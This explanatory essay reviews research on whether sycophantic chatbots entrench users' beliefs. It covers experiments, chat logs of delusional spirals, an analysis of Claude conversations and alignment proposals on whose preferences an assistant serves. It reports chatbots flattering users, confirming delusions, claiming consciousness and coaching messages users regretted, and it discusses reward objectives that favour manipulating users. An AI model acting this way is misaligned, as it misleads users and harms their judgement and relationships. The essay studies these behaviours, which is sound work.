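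They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read one reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales with the agreeable replies than with the critical ones.

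| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The agreeable replies also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault in letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received agreement, 50% did so, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Neither the tone nor the label significantly affected people's judgements of who was right or their willingness to make amends.

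None of the experiments had a neutral group. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Without a neutral group, though, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from agreement and how much from criticism. Suppose Charlie has quarrelled with his friend and, without a chatbot, would rate how right he was at 4.5 out of 7. The experiment would show a one-point gap if agreement raised his rating to 5.5 and criticism did nothing, or if criticism lowered it to 3.5 and agreement did nothing. The agreeable chatbot would have strengthened his belief only in the first case.

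Political topics test entrenchment better than an imagined quarrel does, because people already have opinions about them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) reported three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate their own intelligence and empathy higher relative to the average person's.

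Standard models are more relevant to everyday use, but Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of these models on political attitudes. The changes in attitudes came from chatbots that researchers had set up to agree or disagree with users.

Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy. They found that one-sided facts drove the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation. A developer who removed the validation but kept the one-sided facts might therefore make a chatbot less pleasant without making it any less likely to harden opinions.

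People can also become surer of an opinion without switching sides. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured both kinds of change by having 304 people rate their beliefs from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI's response. On matters of opinion, half the responses supported the person's view and half opposed it. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident ones also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but less often made them switch sides. A surprising number of people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on. An AI's agreement can therefore fail to reinforce a belief because the user doesn't recognise it.

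### Agreeable chatbots against neutral ones

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included the missing comparison and followed people for three weeks. They recruited 1,400 US adults, roughly representative in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364. Participants used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because unquestioning support could do harm.

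All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o. The model tended to be agreeable even without instructions to be, so the researchers had to run the neutral chatbot's replies through it a second time to remove validating language.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one. Their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, they showed no significant change in intellectual humility or in how they rated themselves against the average person. The self-rating result differs from what Rathje and colleagues found after brief conversations, though their comparison groups may explain part of the difference.

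Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether agreement makes people think worse of someone they have fallen out with. In a separate experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. This makes it more likely that criticism explains a good part of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' results, but it doesn't settle the matter, because blaming someone else isn't quite the same as believing you are right.

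Sycophancy did affect users, mostly in how they related to others. Users of the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to follow its advice, which tended to be more self-focused than the other chatbots' advice. They also became relatively more inclined to turn to their chatbot instead of friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), but spent no less time with other people.

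These changes could contribute to entrenchment indirectly. In another of the experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. The difference was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the sycophantic chatbot would report the stronger feeling about 57% of the time. But if Charlie feels that he has talked enough, he is less likely to ring his sister, who might have told him he was wrong.

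### An ordinary chatbot against none

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether using an ordinary assistant hardens people's views compared with not using one. Their study involved about 1,500 US adults and 30 decision tasks that other researchers had designed. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on people's values, such as deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation.

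Each participant did ten tasks, and began each one by saying which way they were leaning, for example towards giving a little or a lot. They then decided without help in roughly a third of the tasks, and in the rest they talked for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot, designed to resemble ChatGPT, or one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

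The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the user's leaning than one that opposed it, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. If people took its arguments at face value, their choices should have moved in the direction they already leaned, up or down. The table shows the results in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chatbot.

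| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that favoured the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change among people leaning up | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change among people leaning down | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Change in the gap between them | −0.22 | −0.03 |

Talking to the ordinary chatbot moved both groups towards each other and closed about a fifth of the gap between them, which was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot. The estimated effect was convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in 10 of those it was at least marginally significant. Only one task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed divergence by that standard. With 30 tests, one such result could easily be chance. The effect was about the same for moral and non-moral tasks, and for tasks with and without a correct answer.

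Of 249 researchers surveyed in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82.3% wrongly predicted that it would push people further apart rather than closer together. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which Conlon and Schwardmann concede may have encouraged the second prediction. Among the few experts who expected convergence, many thought that flattery would backfire and make people reconsider, but the more sycophantic chatbot produced less convergence.

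The ordinary chatbot moderated people's beliefs, but the more sycophantic one left them about where they would have been without any conversation. The two chatbots differed only in the instruction to be more sycophantic, so this is some evidence that sycophancy matters. But the extra agreement didn't push people beyond their starting positions.

These results are about choices, but a person can make a more moderate choice while remaining just as sure which side is right. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore also asked people how confident they were that the best decision lay on one side or the other of a fixed threshold. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly change the gap in this confidence between people who leaned in opposite directions. It did make people more confident overall that they had decided well, which was partly justified on tasks with a correct answer, because their accuracy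 on those tasks improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

### Why a flattering chatbot could moderate people

Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with their model described earlier, in which people discount the flattery they expect. An ordinary chatbot flatters about as much as people expect, but the more sycophantic one flatters more, so people don't fully correct for it.

Several exploratory results fit this account. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, which would be expected if experience teaches users how much to discount. People also converged more when the chatbot stated more objective facts or mentioned a number close to the correct answer. The chatbot's selection of arguments predicted people's choices better than its praise did, which agrees with Rathje and colleagues' finding about one-sided facts.

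Conlon and Schwardmann found little support for some other explanations. People who chatted for longer didn't converge more, so extra time to think probably wasn't the cause. If people had already thought of the arguments in favour of their leanings, the arguments against might have had more effect, but they didn't.

Still, the evidence for discounting is indirect, and two other studies seem to conflict with it. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. These participants seem to have discounted criticism instead of flattery. Perhaps people correct for a chatbot's slant when working out a tax bill but not when the subject is politics or their own behaviour. Or they may discount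 some of its agreement without thinking of it as bias.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether ordinary assistants flatter more than the chatbot in the experiment. They sent the opening messages from all 30 tasks, written once for each leaning, to the 102 other models mentioned earlier. Of these, 73.5% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the chatbot with the added instruction. There has been no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. The comparison covers only a model's first reply to a stranger. An assistant that keeps notes on its user may agree more, as Jain and colleagues found when they gave models profiles of students.

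### Which chatbots people prefer

People tend to prefer agreement to criticism. In live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the agreeable chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality than the critical one's, and were 13% more willing to use the agreeable chatbot again. Rathje and colleagues' participants consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones.

Users also tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them when a neutral one is available. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and pick the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging one more often called its advice objective.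 So users can distinguish between feeling understood and getting good advice, and many still choose the chatbot that makes them feel understood.

However, people don't seem to want unlimited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Participants wanted the same chatbot again about 65% of the time, and the extra sycophancy lowered this by 1.5 percentage points, an only marginally significant difference. These results are consistent with the others because the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. They suggest that people like a moderate amount of agreement, roughly what companies now supply.

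The kind of task probably matters as well. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more likely to want a chatbot's help with tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, and less likely to want it with moral ones. Someone trying to earn a bonus for accuracy has a reason to prefer information to reassurance, which Charlie, lying awake over his friend, may not have.

### Whether the changes last

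Most of these experiments measured beliefs minutes after a conversation. The best evidence that chatbots can have a longer effect comes from those that argue against their users. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that conversations with a chatbot produced a lasting fall in belief in conspiracy theories. According to Wu and colleagues, the chatbot tailored its counterarguments to each person. The same researchers' 2026 experiments, described earlier, found a similar immediate effect.

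These results show that beliefs people already hold can change after one conversation. But the researchers had told the chatbot to argue, so we can't tell from this how an ordinary assistant would respond to a conspiracy theorist. A person who goes to an assistant for support probably won't tell it to argue.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgements over two weeks. Fifty-three people, mostly young adults in Hong Kong, used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that argued for a more lenient view of actions they had rated above 5 and a stricter view of those they had rated below 5. They had neutral conversations about four other cases.

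Forty-seven people returned about two weeks later. For cases where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating was 7.48 before the conversation, 6.98 right after it, and 6.81 at the follow-up. Only 26 people had rated any case low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. Their ratings of those cases rose from 3.19 to 4.44, then to 4.67. Ratings of the other cases didn't change significantly.

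Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger after the conversation, but the further change wasn't statistically significant. Some of the change could also have occurred because people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time. The comparison cases started near the middle, so they wouldn't show this tendency. Teng and colleagues say additional analyses ruled out this explanation.

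Even if the result holds, it is evidence that persuasion lasts, not that entrenchment does, because the chatbot always opposed people's first judgements. It also moved people towards the middle of the scale, the reverse of what Charlie's chatbot does. The study does suggest that people can be poor judges of such influence, since participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one.

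### Severe cases

Some people's beliefs have hardened far more than any of these experiments would predict. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat histories of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. *The Dynamics of Delusion* appears to have analysed the same logs. Some users believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or that their chatbot was conscious. One died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

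A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of most human raters 78% of the time in a sample. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5%, the chatbot described the user or their ideas as hugely important, for instance by telling someone that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. Chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against what the user believed. All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as conscious, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot had claimed or implied that it was.

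These logs show what was in the conversations, which news reports can only partly describe. But they can't show how common such cases are, because the users came through a survey about harm, a support group or journalists. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, which is why delusions appear in every remaining log.

We also can't tell from the logs what caused the harm. They don't show how the same people would have fared without a chatbot, and the study has no comparison group of unharmed users who talked to the same models. If those models flatter everyone in 70% of their messages, the flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded when most users don't. People who are already becoming unwell may also write longer and stranger messages, and so get stranger replies. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and that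 they lack diagnoses for most of these people.

A review of psychiatrists' case notes found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The review includes only people who had contact with a clinic, and it has no comparison group. A broad sample of conversations, such as the 1.5 million that The Decoder reports Anthropic analysed, is a better starting point for estimating how common such harm is and whether users come to regret it.

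### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used the more sycophantic chatbot stayed 0.18 standard deviations further apart than people who used the ordinary one. A researcher who tested only those two chatbots could correctly report that sycophancy keeps people closer to their first leanings. But comparison with the group that used no chatbot shows that the sycophantic chatbot failed to moderate people's views, not that it pushed them further apart.

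The comparison with no chatbot is useful to someone deciding whether to consult an assistant at all, and the comparison between versions is useful to a developer deciding how agreeable to make one. If people will use some assistant anyway, a more flattering version could leave them with mistaken opinions that another version would have corrected.

The subject of the conversation could matter too. In many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, participants had formed their leanings only a minute or so earlier, and the chatbot could tell them something they didn't know. People are more attached to their politics and to their side of a quarrel than to such recent leanings. In a quarrel, the chatbot also has only one person's account to work from. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have stronger effects on beliefs tied to people's identity. Their moral tasks showed the same convergence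 as the rest, but deciding whether to give part of $3 to a stranger is very different from deciding whether to forgive a brother.

A chatbot can also do more harm when it controls all the evidence, as it did in Batista and Griffiths' 2-4-6 experiment, than when users can check some of its output themselves, such as the arithmetic on a tax bill.

Length of use might explain why the severe cases look so different from the experiments. Some of the 19 users exchanged tens of thousands of messages over months. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had 12 conversations, choosing from 16 topics, and their chatbots kept no memory between conversations. Their certainty stayed flat, but we can't infer from this what would happen if someone returned to the same belief every evening with an assistant that remembered it. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users became deluded over as many as 100 rounds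 on a single question, and no experiment described here has tried anything similar with people.

It is also unclear who is most at risk. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. But in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that inexperience may matter more than heavy use.

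But these analyses concern ordinary differences between people and small average effects, so they could easily miss rare, severe reactions. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand within three weeks. If Ibrahim and colleagues' four groups were equal in size, about 340 people used the sycophantic chatbot, and there would be a 71% chance that none of them were seriously harmed. At the same rate, 100,000 out of a hundred million users would be.

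## Whether users later reject what was reinforced, and whether that settles the matter

The worry about Charlie's chatbot is that it reinforces a belief he would later reject. "Would later reject" could mean that Charlie actually comes to regret the belief, that he would have dropped it if he had never used the chatbot, or that he would reject it if he could think it over with good information and no pressure, even if he never gets the chance.

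Whether users later regret a belief can differ from whether they would have dropped it without the chatbot, and from whether they would reject it if they knew all the facts. Suppose Charlie believes his friend is pulling away. He would have accepted the friend's explanation in March, but the chatbot's agreement stops him, and he never regrets his belief. Suppose also that the explanation was a polite lie and the friend really is pulling away. Charlie would then keep the belief if he knew all the facts. If his sister eventually shamed him out of it, he would regret a belief that was true.

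### Regret in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence on actual regret. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. To protect users' privacy, one language model screened out irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a generous standard on a four-level scale.

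About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or made things up. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

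Charlie's situation is typical of the conversations that could distort beliefs, which most often concerned what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Claude contributed to the distortion more by agreeing with users than by inventing facts. In most of the patterns, the distortion grew during the conversation as users built on each confirmation.

These grades describe what a conversation could do to someone, but about 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. According to a summary of about 50 such cases, most users still expressed the belief rather than regret. A language model wrote that summary, so "most" is not a measured proportion.

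Another 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, showed signs that users had acted against their own values. A summary of about 50 of these describes people sending partners, relatives and exes messages that Claude had written or coached. They often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

People seem to regret the messages more than the beliefs, but this is partly because of how the researchers identified the cases. They counted regret as one of the signs that someone had acted against their values, whereas they counted a false belief as adopted if the person acted on it. People may also discover a bad message sooner, since it can get an angry reply within the hour, while a false belief about a friend may go unchallenged for years.

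Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' judgement had a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The share was also above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted against their values. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

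The researchers then tested whether a preference model would discourage such replies. They wrote 360 prompts meant to tempt an assistant into, for example, confirming a dubious claim or making a moral judgement for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies chose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from didn't substantially change the share of chosen replies that were bad. The preference model therefore didn't reliably penalise bad replies, though it didn't favour them as strongly as users' ratings would suggest. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies sometimes graded the same advice differently because one reply added something like "but you know best".

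### Why missing regret proves little

If Charlie never regrets believing that his friend was pulling away, the belief may have been true, or the chatbot may have entrenched it so thoroughly that he never questions it. In both cases he is content, rates the chatbot highly and keeps using it.

Counting the users who express regret can make a worse assistant look better. Suppose assistants A and B each leave 1,000 users with the same false belief. A's users stay fairly open to correction, so 400 eventually realise their mistake, and 200 of those tell the assistant. B agrees with its users so often that only 50 ever realise their mistake, and 25 of those tell the assistant. By this measure B looks eight times safer, although 350 more of its users still hold the false belief.

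Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who changed their mind later. For this reason, they think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. But labelling errors could make the figures too high, because these events are so rare. If the grading model wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 as showing an adopted false belief, those errors would account for 150 of the 720 conversations flagged.

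Regret isn't clear evidence of harm. Someone may regret a message only because it got a cold reply, even though it expressed exactly what they felt. People can also be talked into regret, as when a new convert to conspiracy theories regrets having trusted a vaccine.

Knowing whether a belief was true helps in interpreting a user's lack of regret. Charlie's lack of regret is a bad sign if his friend was in hospital the whole time, but no cause for alarm if the friend was avoiding him. Religious convictions can't be checked this way. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them across many conversations, which would pick up later regrets but couldn't show why some people never have any.

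### Without the assistant, or on reflection

To find out whether users would have changed their minds anyway, researchers need to compare them with people who didn't use the assistant. Some short experiments have done this and don't suggest that ordinary assistants prevent many changes of mind. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, hardly any believers in the control group moved to the doubting half of the scale, so there was almost no change for an assistant to prevent in that time. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used an ordinary chatbot stuck to their first leanings less than those who decided alone.

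The participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* reversed some of their judgements within two weeks, with no assistant involved. But an assistant that kept someone to one answer might only make them more consistent. None of these studies covers months of daily use.

We can observe how information changes people's beliefs, though we can't directly observe what they would believe after ideal reflection. Costello and colleagues' chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories much more when it could use facts, which suggests that better-informed people would hold those beliefs less firmly. This evidence is limited because the chatbot chose the facts and was instructed to persuade.

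*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses having assistants aim for what users would want if they knew more or thought harder. This works well when someone's deeper aims stay the same and they only learn how to achieve them. But if a user, Alice, wants a burger because her values have changed, no medical fact can show that her new values are better or worse informed than her old ones.

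There is also no neutral way to get someone to reflect. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, and that their answers depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them. So asking Charlie to think again affects what he concludes. Some philosophers have tried to avoid this problem by imagining an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm. Roderick Firth even made this observer omniscient. Carroll and colleagues point out that no developer could put a user into such a state and collect ratings.

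### Which version of the person should decide

Charlie may want different things from his assistant in January, in June and in ten years' time. This matters less for a purely factual belief. Charlie can't make his friend loyal by believing it, so the evidence should count for more than what he wants at any of those times. But evidence can't determine how much comfort he should get, or whether Alice should have her burger.

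The best argument for following an earlier self is that people sometimes make commitments. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas once he hears the Sirens. The philosopher Jon Elster used this story as his model of how people bind themselves against a weakness they foresee. Alice did much the same with her rule against unhealthy food. Carroll and colleagues note that people often rely on others to enforce such rules, and that an AI system can credibly commit to a plan if the user can't switch it off.

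Following the earlier self also gives some protection against manipulation, because opinions that the assistant produces later don't count. But when Charlie rated some replies highly in January, he didn't ask anyone to hold him to those views in June. Alice foresaw that she would waver and said what to do about it, which gives her earlier wish an authority that his ratings lack.

The argument for following the present self is autonomy. Adults can normally abandon their own resolutions, and an assistant that refused Alice's dinner order because of something she said last spring might seem controlling. Derek Parfit's "present-aim theory", described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), applies a similar idea to rationality: a person acts rationally by following the aims they have now, without giving special weight to aims they will have later. Parfit also doubted that anyone could judge their life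 from outside time, since people always judge it at a particular moment. But an assistant may have helped shape the present self. If a chatbot has agreed with Charlie for six months, Charlie may sincerely ask for more agreement partly because of the chatbot's influence.

The later self has experience that the earlier self lacked. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers experiences that change what people care about in ways they can't foresee. Having a child is the usual example. A parent knows something about parenthood that they couldn't have known beforehand. But Paul doesn't conclude that the later self's preferences should always take priority. As Carroll and colleagues summarise her view, there is no rational basis for a decision that changes the self in this way.

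Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later proposed a test for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Under this test, a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge might have manipulated that judgement, and suggested that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it.

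Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives another reason to be cautious about later approval. It examines preferences that adapt to what is available without the person intending it, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If Charlie loses touch with his friends and comes to prefer evenings with his chatbot, his contentment is only weak evidence that the chatbot has been good for him. But adaptation isn't always a mistake. Someone who goes deaf and comes to love painting may have adapted very well.

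An assistant could also serve the person the user hopes to become. The philosopher Benjamin Lang has proposed AI advisers designed around people's aspirations and identity over time. Another philosopher, Matthieu Queloz, objected that somebody with more power could use such advisers to manipulate people. Lang (2025) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that his design should rule out third-party interference if developers follow it.

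In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew suggests a compromise, which is to take a weighted average of what the different selves want. Diana, whose AI trainer nudges her to exercise, shows how much depends on the weights. In Carroll and colleagues' example, tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Energised Diana scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. If tired Diana's judgement has weight $w$ and energised Diana's has $1-w$, the averages for a single step are

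$$\text{nudge: } 100 - 200w, \qquad \text{leave alone: } 110w - 100.$$

With equal weights, nudging Diana scores 0 and leaving her alone scores −45, so the trainer should nudge her. It should leave her alone only if tired Diana has more than about 65% of the weight. But the payoffs are the same in the story of Bob and the conspiracy theories, so equal weights would also favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Most people would want different weights for Bob and Diana, but a designer can't work out from the scores which weights to use.

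Carroll and colleagues argue that this problem affects every general formula. If two cases have identical numbers, any rule that uses only the numbers must treat them the same way. Someone has to add the judgement that exercise is good for Diana or that Bob's new beliefs are false.

### Eight objectives and their failures

The eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare are different answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

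| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, about that moment | It can favour changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, about everything | It ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, about everything | It can lock in the starting preferences or make the later person miserable |
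| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on improving how people would develop alone, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter how they develop | It may allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | It can still favour influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, and it makes the system less capable |
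| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Someone has to pick that version, and satisfying it can push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | It may allow little except doing nothing |

Each meaning of "would later reject" roughly corresponds to one of these objectives. Final reward is determined by the user's eventual approval or regret, and natural-shifts reward by the judgement they would have formed without the system. Privileged reward is determined by their reflective endorsement, if the designer picks an ideally informed version of them. All of these objectives can fail, so a developer can't solve the problem by picking one meaning and training the assistant to maximise the corresponding objective.

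Training for a lack of regret would be particularly risky, because a system scored only on whether users are satisfied at the end has an incentive to make them satisfied by any available means. In the Bob example, final reward favours influencing him even when there is only one step.

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid having to choose between selves. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. It requires every version of the person who could come about to do at least as well under the assistant's policy $\pi$ as under inaction, by that version's own scores:

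$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(x_t)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(x_t)\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

From the policies that pass, the designer picks one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another. None of the other seven objectives guarantees that every version will be at least as well off as without the system.

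The vetoes protect natural Bob from conspiracy theories, but they also stop tired Diana's trainer from nudging her. They would also leave Charlie with very little help. If he would now rather be left alone than questioned, he can veto questions that a later Charlie would be grateful for. The later Charlie can veto flattery in the same way. The chatbot may then have to avoid the subject of his friend.

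Carroll and colleagues roughly labelled the behaviour that each objective recommends in five examples. Only ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward never led to behaviour they labelled undesirable, mostly because both recommended doing nothing. Behaviour can be questionable even when every version of the user approves of it. For the man who drinks too little water, ParetoUD allows the assistant to make him anxious about dehydration, because every version of him prefers the result to inaction. Carroll and colleagues label this case as hard to assess.

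They suspect that no objective is correct for every situation. But they remain cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of which self matters most, people manage to help friends and relatives whose wishes change.

### Replacing preferences with standards

Perhaps assistants should not aim to satisfy anyone's preferences. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, says most widely deployed systems rest on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that assumption and propose that an assistant should meet the standards of its role, as people expect a doctor or teacher to do. The assistant would still use a user's preferences as evidence about how to help, but satisfying them would no longer be the goal.

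They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Raters who judge whether an answer is truthful or harmless are mostly comparing it with a standard, not reporting what would make their own lives go better.

For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants. When the options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice instead of deciding which is best. It recognises that someone's values can take priority over a passing request, and it lets those values change through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people's interests, and everyone with a stake in the assistant would help negotiate the details.

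On this view, we would judge Charlie's chatbot by how it treated him, regardless of whether he ends up pleased. It did its job if it honestly set out what his friend's silence might mean, even if he later regrets what he decided to do. Flattering him would be a failure even if he always remained grateful for it.

Choosing between selves is still difficult under this proposal. Values may take priority over requests, but Alice could sincerely value both her health and her freedom to change her mind. A developer would also have to teach the standard to a model. A learned standard can become outdated just as learned preferences can, since the training signal is fixed when developers collect it, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* notes. Carroll and colleagues note that a reward function can in principle represent norms as well as preferences, so a developer could adopt the proposal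 and still train with a score. If that score is slightly wrong, training hard against it could cause over-optimisation.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which Zhi-Xuan later co-wrote, argues that neither preference rankings nor loosely written principles represent people's values well enough, and calls for richer, more structured models.

Kanwal and Tran propose governing how preferences develop. They want an assistant's influence to leave people with values that are coherent, grounded in evidence and endorsed on reflection, and they want people protected from manipulation. They point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences deliberately, so influence isn't wrong in itself. Their approach would in principle allow Diana's nudges if she would endorse them on reflection, but applying it requires finding out what she would endorse.

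Kazeev and Phan (2026) reply more directly in *Position*. They agree that preferences are the wrong target but distrust negotiation, because people with harmful values could end up endorsing those values through a fair procedure. They would instead train assistants to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Users could still decide matters such as tone, local conventions and legitimate trade-offs between values. Developers would check accuracy with tests of forecasting and calibration, not with users' approval.

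Kazeev and Phan also warn against judging assistants by results alone. Exaggerated confidence in a treatment can make patients more likely to stick to it, so an assistant trained only to improve outcomes would learn to tell helpful lies. They therefore rule out dishonesty, whatever its benefits. Charlie's chatbot would not be allowed to assure him that his friend still cares just because this would cheer him up and get him to ring. It could still choose what to emphasise and when to raise it, as a tactful doctor does.

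These limits would largely solve Charlie's problem, since an accurate assistant wouldn't treat a few days' silence as proof of rejection. They wouldn't solve Alice's, because her assistant could be accurate, honest and lawful whether it ordered the burger or refused. Kazeev and Phan leave contested goals like hers to the user, which doesn't help when what she wanted last spring conflicts with what she wants tonight.

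## How design for engagement changes the problem

A company that sells an assistant has to keep its customers, whatever standards it sets for the assistant's answers. A developer could train an assistant to fit the preferences a user stated at the start, to win the user's approval of each reply, or to increase engagement, meaning measured use such as message counts, session length and return visits. These targets can favour quite different replies. Critics often say that users' beliefs harden because companies make assistants flattering to keep people talking, but only training for engagement aims to keep people talking.

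### One evening, three targets

The table gives invented scores for three replies the chatbot could send on the evening in June when Charlie's friend has been silent for three days. In January Charlie was sure the friend was pulling away, but since March he has thought the friend is just busy.

| Reply | Score from his January ratings | Chance of a thumbs-up tonight | Messages he sends afterwards |
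|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is pulling away | 1.5 | 20% | 3 |
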